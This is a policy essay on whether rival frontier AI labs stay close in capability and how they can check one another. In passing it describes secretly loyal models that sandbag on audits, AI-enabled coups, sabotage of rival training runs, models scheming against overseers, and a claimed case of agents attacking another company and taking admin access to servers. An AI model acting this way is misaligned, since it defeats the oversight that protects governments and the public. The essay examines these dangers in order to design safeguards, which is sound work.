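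Secrecy therefore hurts the public more than the leading labs. It cuts off distillation and most published methods, which open-weight developers and other outsiders depend on. Staff moves between labs, announcements and access to chips help keep the leaders level for longer. The gap between the leaders could stay small for years while their lead over the public grew.

### What could pull them apart

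Unequal compute is the simplest threat to the balance between labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI outspent those two by even more. Anthropic stayed level with OpenAI despite spending less, so a moderate difference in spending hasn't been decisive so far.

Rapid growth in computing capacity also shortens the time a lab with less compute needs to reach the leader's present level. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If each lab's share stays the same, a lab with half the leader's compute will have the leader's present amount in seven months, and a lab with a tenth will need almost two years.

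Compute may matter more once AI does most of the research, because a lab with more chips can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Epoch AI warns that this could widen the capability gap between labs even if the compute gap stays fixed.

Rising costs could also reduce the number of competing labs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Building a frontier model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, which tends to favour a monopoly. Other trends favour competition. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year, and more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, up from four in the previous two decades. Davidson and colleagues consider such trends weaker overall.

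The record since then is mixed. In April 2025 they noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped a leading science benchmark. In November 2026 the same three companies led Artificial Analysis' index. High costs seem to have kept newcomers from joining them, but haven't yet forced any of the three out.

A leading lab can also act to stay ahead. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors, perhaps on national security grounds, or use its models to sabotage a rival's training runs. They consider sabotage risky, but more likely if the government supports it or nobody can trace it. A government could also open a gap between labs just by merging several projects into one. Davidson and colleagues think this could create a lead of many years.

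All of these would probably take a while to work, but recursive self-improvement might not. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that having the top companies only a few months apart may offer little protection once AI greatly accelerates AI research. She sees a good chance that whichever company is slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers will quickly build systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's, though she says much depends on how fast the feedback loop runs.

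### Two labs on the same curve

A simplified example illustrates Cotra's point. Lab B does everything lab A does, three months later. In the steady case, capability doubles every twelve months. In the accelerating case, better AI speeds up research, so the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. The first doubling still takes twelve months, but the second takes six and the third takes three.

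| Month | Steady: A | Steady: B | A ÷ B | Accelerating: A | Accelerating: B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 23 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 4 |

Lab B is three months behind in every row. With steady growth, its disadvantage stays the same in capability too. With accelerating growth, lab A goes from slightly better to four times as capable, although lab B has made no mistakes and lost no time. In the accelerating case the ratio follows a simple rule:

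**A ÷ B = 1 + lag ÷ months left**

"Months left" counts down to month 24, when the formula reaches infinity, so real progress would have to slow before then. Under this rule, outsiders fall further behind than rival labs do because their lag is longer. In month 23, lab A's system would be 8.5 times as capable as the best tools at a hospital seven and a half months behind it.

Suppose that lab B in the model also closes a tenth of the remaining gap every month by hiring lab A's staff and copying its ideas. Lab B gradually draws level if growth is steady, but if growth accelerates, it gains ground only until about month 14, when lab A's capability starts to grow by more than 10% a month. The gap then widens, even though lab B copies as well as before. Years of close competition are therefore weak evidence that the labs will stay close once research speeds up.

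In this model, Cotra's argument also seems to have a limit. If progress stops at a capability of 24 because the easy improvements run out, lab A gets there in month 23 and lab B in month 26. The huge gap closes after those three months unless lab A has used the time to make it permanent, for example by sabotaging lab B or persuading the government to shut it down. Whether a short lead is decisive depends partly on how much damage a much stronger system can do in three months, and on whether anyone tries to use it that way.

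### How fast the loop might run

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is about the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Progress would be nine times as fast as it has been recently, so a lab two months behind would trail by about a year and a half of progress at recent rates.

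His follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. The 60% is consistent with his earlier 40% for three years' progress in four months, because progress that fast would also meet the one-year deadline. Much of the difference could come from the longer deadline, so the new estimate isn't necessarily more alarming.

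Davidson also acknowledges that the inputs are uncertain. In the discussion of the follow-up, he called it "totally fair" to say that he should have used a much wider range for how far software can improve. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

These estimates apply only after full automation, which hasn't happened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives full automation a bit less than a 30% chance by the end of 2028, about twice the author's earlier figure. Multiplying that by Davidson's 40% gives a little over a one in ten chance that full automation happens by then and is followed by three years' progress in four months. This is very rough, since the two forecasters may mean different things by full automation.

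AI already speeds up part of the work, but people disagree about how much. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a median estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding. The average in an internal Anthropic survey in April was a fourfold speedup. METR found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but suspected this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Progress shows signs of speeding up in at least one field, cybersecurity. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this is a new trend or an isolated jump. Its suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solve nearly all of them. The two models come from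 different labs, so faster progress doesn't have to separate rivals immediately.

### The objection from compute and slow experiments

Much of AI research consists of waiting, but the accelerating case assumes that better AI researchers speed up all of it. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines two obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and better algorithms often require experiments that use a lot of compute. Even a brilliant AI researcher can't run the training or the experiments without available chips.

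Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project and experiments take the other half. Doubling the speed of coding would make the project only 1.3 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only twice as fast. On these assumptions, the labs would stay close to the steady columns of the table.

Eth and Davidson think that a runaway loop is possible anyway. They cite evidence on how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that the loop could outrun diminishing returns, and they find possible workarounds for both obstacles. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview modestly supports their view, since a later version of the model solved a range that the earlier one had failed to solve. Labs can evidently make useful gains between big launches, but this falls far short of showing that they could make three years' worth of gains in four months.

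Another version of the objection is that real-world testing limits the speed of AI development. Cotra describes this idea, which is computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's, in their published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to try it in real conditions and learn from its failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. This limit would slow a secretive leader more than an open one, because a model kept inside the company is never tried in most of the situations where customers would use it. It would slow research on AI itself less, because a lab can run those tests on its own computers.

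If experiments do limit the pace of AI research, a lab that is three months behind but has twice the compute could run twice as many experiments and overtake the leader. The objection therefore weakens Cotra's argument about short leads, but it makes unequal compute a more serious threat to the balance between labs.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect that a feedback loop based on software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If progress also needs better chips and many more of them, power could spread more widely, because the loop would have to run through chip designers, factories and their suppliers across many countries. Lab A would then depend on firms that also sell to lab B.

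## How one lab can check another

If lab B is about as advanced as lab A, it has the skill and computing power to examine lab A's models, replace its products and resist its attacks. Whether it does any of this depends on what it can find out about lab A and what it would gain. Some of these checks also protect outsiders such as hospitals and ministries, while others mainly protect lab B.

### Testing a rival's models

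An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider this one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A chief executive could have the company's AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successors, until a disloyal version reached a ministry or an army. In April 2025 they thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, but expected it to become much easier once AI does most AI research.

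An auditor could look for a secret loyalty by testing the model on a huge variety of inputs, studying its internal activity, and going through its training data and code. Few organisations could do this well. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors with much weaker AI might miss a loyalty, and that if one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit it. A rival with equally good models is therefore better placed than almost anyone else to do the audit.

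But lab B also needs access to the training data or the inside of the model, because lab A's leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to hide its abilities by doing badly on tests. Lab A has strong reasons not to give a competitor that access.

A second team of testers is useful even if it is no more skilled than the first, because different teams miss different things. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with the leading labs, argued in a September 2026 talk that rivals should test one another's models before release. According to 李's Chinese report on the talk, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk compared this to proofreading, since authors stop seeing their own mistakes. Suppose lab A's tests have a 60% chance of finding a fault. If lab B's tests have the same chance and are independent of lab A's, at least one lab will find the fault 84% of the time. If lab B only repeats lab A's tests, the chance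 stays at 60%.

By testing lab A's model, lab B would learn a competitor's weak points and perhaps get a chance to embarrass it. A ministry that uses the model benefits only if lab A fixes the faults lab B finds or somebody warns the ministry about them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this once in public. According to OpenAI (2025), the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models that summer, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

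OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following a developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting tricks to get round safety training | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | Refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
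| Not scheming against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse |

One odd failure came in a test where Opus 4 had to protect a password. The model recognized in its written reasoning that the user was trying to extract the password, but then revealed it in its answer.

Anthropic looked for different problems, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists as flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

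The exchange showed that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. OpenAI said Anthropic's concerns largely matched its own research priorities, so the exchange produced fewer new findings than one might hope. OpenAI also warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better and the tests were deliberately difficult.

The exchange covered only released models, which is its main limitation for anyone worried about internal ones. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and was holding back its stronger mathematics model, and Anthropic's tests covered neither.

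In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal agreement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that reporting, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. It too would have covered only models already on sale.

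Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. He suggests some plausible ones. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could train its own model on the rival's answers. A competitor's written warning would also be awkward in court if the company released the model anyway and someone got hurt. These risks fall on the company immediately, while the benefits of safer models go to many people. Ehsan writes for investors and is guessing at motives, but the incentives he describes are real.

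There is no public sign that OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's internal models since. Musk's version would go further than the exchange or the abandoned deal because it would give rivals access before release. He suggests using activity logs to catch testers who try to copy a model. Like other checks tied to release, his version would miss a model that a lab keeps for itself.

New methods might make labs less reluctant. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments. If lab B could run secret tests on lab A's model without either seeing the other's secrets, labs would have less reason to fear copying. Outsiders would still need to see the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have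 both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

### Selling to the same governments

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no one company is a single point of failure. Lab B can provide this check without knowing anything about lab A's internal models, and it has a strong incentive to take part because the government pays it. The government can switch suppliers if lab A raises its prices, cuts off access or turns out to be untrustworthy.

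Protection against secret loyalties is more complicated. Suppose each supplier's system has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to someone else, independent of the others.

| Number of suppliers | At least one system is disloyal | Every system is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |

If a government buys AI systems from three companies instead of one, it is very unlikely that one person controls all of them, but the chance that somebody controls some of them almost triples. Which risk matters more depends on what the loyal systems do in a crisis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that secret control of 10% of the systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing. He explained that most historical coups succeed by convincing everyone else that resistance is pointless, so a small force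 can win if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. A government that buys from several labs therefore needs systems that will actively resist an illegal takeover, and those are harder to design safely than systems that simply stop.

The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Davidson and colleagues point out that many defence contractors might use the leading lab's AI to design their products, because they couldn't compete otherwise. Military robots from three different contractors could then have the same hidden flaw.

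Buying from several labs also doesn't narrow the public gap, since the government still gets only the models those labs sell.

### Fighting off an attack

Lab B can defend a computer network against lab A's model without access to that model, but it needs access to the network. If the target is its own network, lab B has that access and an overwhelming reason to act. It has a commercial reason to defend a customer, but its main reasons to defend a hospital that buys nothing from it are goodwill and publicity.

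Lab B's AI can also help with defence by giving advice. Davidson's interview describes how a head of state who wants to remove checks on their power faces a long struggle with courts, legislatures and political opponents. If only the head of state's side has very capable AI, it gets a big advantage in planning each move. Lab B could cancel much of that advantage by giving the other side a comparable system. But lab B would then be taking sides against a government that can regulate it, which many companies would rather not do.

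Recent experience suggests that noticing an attack can be the hard part. Musk claimed that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, for a week before OpenAI noticed, and that they gained administrator access to OpenAI's own servers. Musk competes with OpenAI and may have exaggerated. If he is roughly right, a lab can miss serious misbehaviour by its own systems for days, and a rival that can't see the lab's logs would be even less likely to notice it.

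### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can make AI companies more careful, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". If Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and publishes its methods, other companies can copy them, and have a reason to if the practice attracts staff or customers. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects from customers and the media.

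Lab B needs to know only what lab A visibly does and what recruits think of it, so this check works best on what people can see. Outsiders benefit when the practice protects them, for instance by making a model harder to misuse. Hadshar and Davidson's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) adds that competition favours safer products only to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can hardly reward lab A for using an internal model responsibly if they don't know it exists.

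OpenAI recently matched a rival's promise within weeks but had delivered only part of it two months later, which shows how the race works and where it can stall. Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as its employees, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of groups, but finds that they fall short of Altman's promise.

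Competition may not fully explain that part either, since OpenAI may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic. It presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this theory, since it justifies building the company he runs. He acknowledges its main difficulty, which is that a leading company has more influence over others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he proposes supplementing companies' example with laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

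### Publicity and lobbying

Lab B can also tell journalists, regulators or legislators what lab A has done. Forethought counts this as an advantage of having several projects, because more organisations then have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. Lab B may win customers from lab A or get its rival regulated more strictly. If the accusation is true, outsiders benefit too, whatever lab B's motives.

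Musk, for example, has publicly criticized OpenAI and Anthropic. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) quotes him mocking people at the two companies for warning of a 10% chance of human extinction while asking investors how many shares they want. His criticism pointed to a real tension at Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, but the same article notes that OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, partly for safety reasons. People also have good grounds to discount criticism from a competitor such as Musk.

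Musk was also using statements the companies had made in public. To expose the misuse of an internal model, lab B would need evidence from inside lab A, most likely from an employee who had left or was willing to leak. If AI systems replace most of lab A's researchers, there will be fewer such people.

### One project or several

These checks are the main argument against merging the leading labs into one project, as some people in the US have proposed. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is significantly more likely with only one frontier project, because nobody outside could audit it and the government would depend on it completely. They still see a serious risk with several equally capable companies. The companies probably won't share their most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, and a few executives or officials could end up controlling them.

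Hadshar and Davidson examine the choice in more detail in a note for Forethought on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A single Western project would end the race between Western companies and might be easier to protect from theft, since there would be fewer security systems to break into and more money to spend on each. But it would have no competitor to expose its faults and much less reason to sell its best systems widely. It would probably also be closer to the US government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five.

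A single project could have safeguards, such as licensing its models to many companies that compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson object that the project would be following such rules by choice and could drop them later, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Their best guess is that merging into a single project would be harmful on balance, but they stress their uncertainty and call their note rough.

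There is also a moral objection to a single project, even if its leaders mean well. If one organisation can overrule everyone else, other people are free only as long as it allows. Its leaders would also lose the ordinary pressure to behave decently that comes from depending on people of similar power. With several projects, some of this pressure remains, at least among the projects themselves. But three organisations are still very few, and they could collude.

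Having several labs creates a race. Forethought warns that racing makes it harder for each project to invest in safety, and harder to slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work may be most valuable. If lab B is three months behind and won't stop, lab A can pause its research for three months before it loses its lead, but if lab B is two weeks behind, lab A can pause for only two weeks. A small gap therefore gives lab A the least time to be careful, even though it also makes lab B a competent auditor and defender.

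Delaying a release sets a lab back less than pausing research, because staff can keep using the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. A close race therefore puts labs under more pressure to cut safety work that would interrupt research than to cut safety tests before a sale. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could feasibly limit the harm from racing between Western companies. They also think races to the top would offset some of that harm, but this second claim is less certain because they say it isn't clear which kind of race would win.

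### Lab A attacks a ministry

Suppose lab A's executives use an internal model to break into a ministry's network and read its messages. Lab B's internal model is about as good, and the ministry buys ordinary products from both labs.

| Check | Before anyone notices | After the ministry finds the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Lab B has seen only the models lab A sells | Lab B could help investigators, if they can get access to the internal model |
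| Supply | The ministry depends less on lab A, but the intruder is still inside | The ministry can switch to lab B's products |
| Defence | Lab B's public model may help staff find flaws | Lab B could lend its internal model |
| Customers and staff | No effect | Some may leave lab A |
| Publicity and lobbying | No effect, unless someone at lab A talks | Lab B can demand penalties |

Testing would be a weak check here, even if lab B had examined the internal model beforehand, because the model has no hidden fault and is doing what its owners tell it to do. Most of the other checks begin only once somebody discovers the attack, and the ministry has to discover it with tools weaker than the attacker's. Defence is the only check that could stop the attack early, and it would work much better if lab B had already lent its own internal model to the ministry. But lending the model would reveal how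 strong it is and take up computing power that lab B could use for research.

Lab B's reasons to help depend heavily on what lab A wants. If lab A wants the details of a contract that lab B is also bidding for, lab B has a strong reason to help the ministry and publicise the attack. If lab A is stealing the ministry's money, lab B loses little directly, although it may help to keep the ministry as a customer or win more of its business.

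Now suppose the ministry is drafting a law that would open both labs' internal models to inspectors, and lab A uses the stolen messages to defeat it. Lab B would escape the inspections too. Its executives might still report what they know, because they think it right or fear being blamed later, but keeping quiet would serve their commercial interest.

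## What happens when rivals cannot see each other's strength

Lab B can hold lab A back only if it has a rough idea of how strong lab A is. If lab B thinks they are level when lab A is a generation ahead, it won't prepare for what lab A can do. If it thinks lab A is ahead when they are level, it may cut safety work, or even try sabotage, to counter a lead that doesn't exist. Political scientists and economists have modeled such mistakes, mostly with states and dictatorships in mind, and their models have led to different conclusions about whether everyone is safer when rivals can see more of each other's strength.

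### Why hidden strength leads to fights

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight wars that badly harm both sides. If both knew how a war would probably go, they could agree beforehand on a similar division of what they dispute and avoid the harm. One of his explanations is that each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reasons to misstate it.

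The same logic applies to two labs. In this example with invented numbers, labs A and B both want a supply of chips worth 100, and a fight over it, in court or by sabotage, would cost each lab 10. Lab B is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. After costs, fighting is worth 20 on average to a weak lab B and 50 to a strong one. Lab A can make one offer.

| Lab A offers | If lab B is weak | If lab B is strong |
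|---|---|---|
| 50 | It accepts and lab A keeps 50 | It accepts and lab A keeps 50 |
| 20 | It accepts and lab A keeps 80 | It fights and lab A gets 30 on average |

If lab A thinks lab B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer is worth 55 to it on average and the high offer only 50, so it makes the low offer. Half the time lab B is strong and fights, which leaves the labs with 80 between them instead of 100. Lab B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak lab B would announce the same thing. If lab A could see lab B's strength, it would make the low offer to a weak lab B and the high offer to a strong one, and they wouldn't fight.

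Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker, and the simplest version of his model allows only one offer. Real labs can negotiate for months and learn about each other in the process. They can also prove their strength instead of just asserting it, but the proof can give away some of their advantage. A state that reveals its war plan may make the plan useless, and a lab that shows how its model works helps its rival copy the model.

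Fearon also explains why two sides might fight even with full information. If one side is about to become much stronger and can't credibly promise to hold back later, the other may prefer to fight now. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, lab A is 1.5 times as capable as lab B in month 18 and four times as capable in month 23. If lab B foresees this, it has a reason to act in month 18.

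In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that a shift in power often results from a choice, such as starting a secret weapons programme. A country has no reason to start one if a rival would certainly notice and attack before it succeeded. If the rival gets only unreliable signs, the country is sometimes tempted to try, and the rival sometimes attacks a country that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro use their model to explain the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. Visibility keeps the peace here only because the rival can credibly threaten to attack. An AI lab has no lawful way to destroy a rival's data centres, so a government would have to make the threat.

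### How ruling groups watch their members

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) studies dictators and the allies who keep them in office, a closer parallel to a small club of labs. These allies are usually a greater danger to a dictator than the public is. Of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32.

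In Svolik's model, the dictator has agreed to share power but can secretly try to take more. His allies can remove him, but they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. They can deter him by threatening to rebel when the signs look bad enough, though he sometimes tries anyway and they sometimes rebel over a false alarm. If he gets away with enough small power grabs, he becomes so strong that his allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel, even if they can see exactly what he is doing.

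Small steps are dangerous because each one may go unnoticed. If a dictator's allies have a 20% chance of noticing each power grab, there is about a one in three chance that they miss five in a row. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue that councils and legislatures can stabilise dictatorships, partly by giving allies regular information about the ruler. These institutions work only while the allies are still strong enough to punish him.

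Unlike the allies in Svolik's model, who can remove the dictator, labs B and C can't remove lab A's executives. Even if they notice lab A pulling ahead, they have to persuade a government, customers or investors to act.

Svolik also separates two problems. *Power-sharing* is keeping peace between the dictator and his allies, and *control* is keeping everyone else from overthrowing them. Solving the first doesn't help the population. A junta whose generals can inspect one another's barracks may last longer than one whose generals can't, and may have more attention to spare for suppressing protests. Similarly, if labs A and B exchanged full reports on their internal models, each would be safer from the other, but a hospital that saw neither report would learn nothing from the exchange.

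### When seeing a rival makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how visibility among rivals affects a race to build a powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability it can't change and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, since careful work slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The teams also have a level of *enmity*, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, when it considers that as bad as a disaster.

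With two teams that can see each other's capability, the result is simple:

**leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)**

With a lead of 0.25 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is only 0.25. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can be completely safe with the same lead.

Solving the model for two teams with full enmity gives the following chances of disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from the range shown.

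| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Real labs know a good deal about their own models, so the top row, ignorance, has the best result but hardly describes them. The realistic comparison is between the lower two rows. Letting each team see its rival's strength makes no difference in the narrow range and raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the wide one. This is evidence against visibility, but weaker evidence than the headline result suggests.

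In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended the model so that a team with a slightly higher score is likely, but not certain, to win. They found that information has two opposite effects. A team that discovers it is far ahead can be careful, while teams that discover they are close cut safety to get in front. The second effect is often larger. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. These findings are worrying for labs as close as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be.

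These results conflict less than they appear to, because the players in each model can do different things with what they learn. Fearon's states can make a better offer, and Debs and Monteiro's can deter a rival. Armstrong's teams can't negotiate, pause or call in a regulator, so they can respond only by changing how careful they are. Visibility between labs is therefore most useful when the labs can slow down together or a government can restrain them. Otherwise, a lab that learns it is two weeks behind may simply hurry.

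The race models also cover only knowledge of capability. An inspector could tell the public whether lab A's model obeys its operators, or whether executives are using it to break into ministries, without telling lab B how close the race is.

### Power that builds up inside a company

A company usually leaves traces as it grows powerful, because it hires people, sells products and buys competitors. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that AI could remove many of these traces. They examine *internal deployment*, in which a company makes an AI system available only to itself. They wrote the paper for Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend).

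AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so labs have a strong incentive to automate their work. Stix and colleagues expect this automation to widen the leader's advantage and give it less reason to sell its best model. A lab could therefore gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed, and democratic institutions might lose control over it gradually or all at once. In Svolik's terms, the dictator would make many grabs for power at once while his allies judged his strength from outdated evidence.

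This is a scenario, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about what happens inside the companies. They found no public evidence either way on whether labs use internal models with minimal scrutiny. They propose, among other measures, that labs give selected government agencies details of an internal model's abilities and safety tests before staff start using it. In return, governments could offer the labs energy and better security. Apollo Research returned to the subject on 23 November 2026 with *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, subtitled "Policymakers Need Visibility Today".

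An extreme version is a secret *intelligence explosion*, in which recursive self-improvement takes AI far beyond human ability within months without the public knowing. A lab might want secrecy to keep rivals from racing harder, or to keep its government from shutting it down or taking it over. AI workers would make secrecy easier, because they can't go to a journalist, and a company can read everything they write and erase their memories.

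There are good reasons to doubt that a lab could hide its strength. Hundreds of employees would have to keep quiet, investors usually want to see products and growing revenue, and a data centre the size of a town is hard to hide. But fewer people would need to keep the secret if a handful of senior researchers directed thousands of AI workers, as they might, and older models could keep earning money for investors. Most of the construction would be finished before the intelligence explosion began, and a data centre that runs AI researchers looks much like one that serves chatbot users.

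Complete secrecy still seems unlikely, given the evidence from 2026. In September, Amodei wrote publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Companies that sell shares to the public also have to tell investors about large risks. Partial secrecy, in which everyone knows that research is speeding up but only a few people know by how much, is much more plausible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

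### A speed-up that outsiders measured nine months late

One such release, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), came on 22 November 2026 and gave OpenAI's pretraining loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

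Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the points, which showed loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the nine months from February to November would bring as much improvement as more than five years at the old rate.

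Testing the finished products hadn't revealed this. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a lab could make a large advance in pretraining that outsiders would barely see in the usual scores.

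People disagree about how alarming the break is. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that public information already explains most of it. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 its president described a new model as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, and the pace should ease once it has caught up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) supports part of this, noting that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

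gw's explanation is plausible, but it is easier to put the pieces together once the curve is public. An attentive rival might have guessed in the spring that OpenAI's pretraining had improved. It would have had much more trouble guessing the size of the improvement.

Loss figures also leave out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rival that tracked only loss would have missed the whole improvement.

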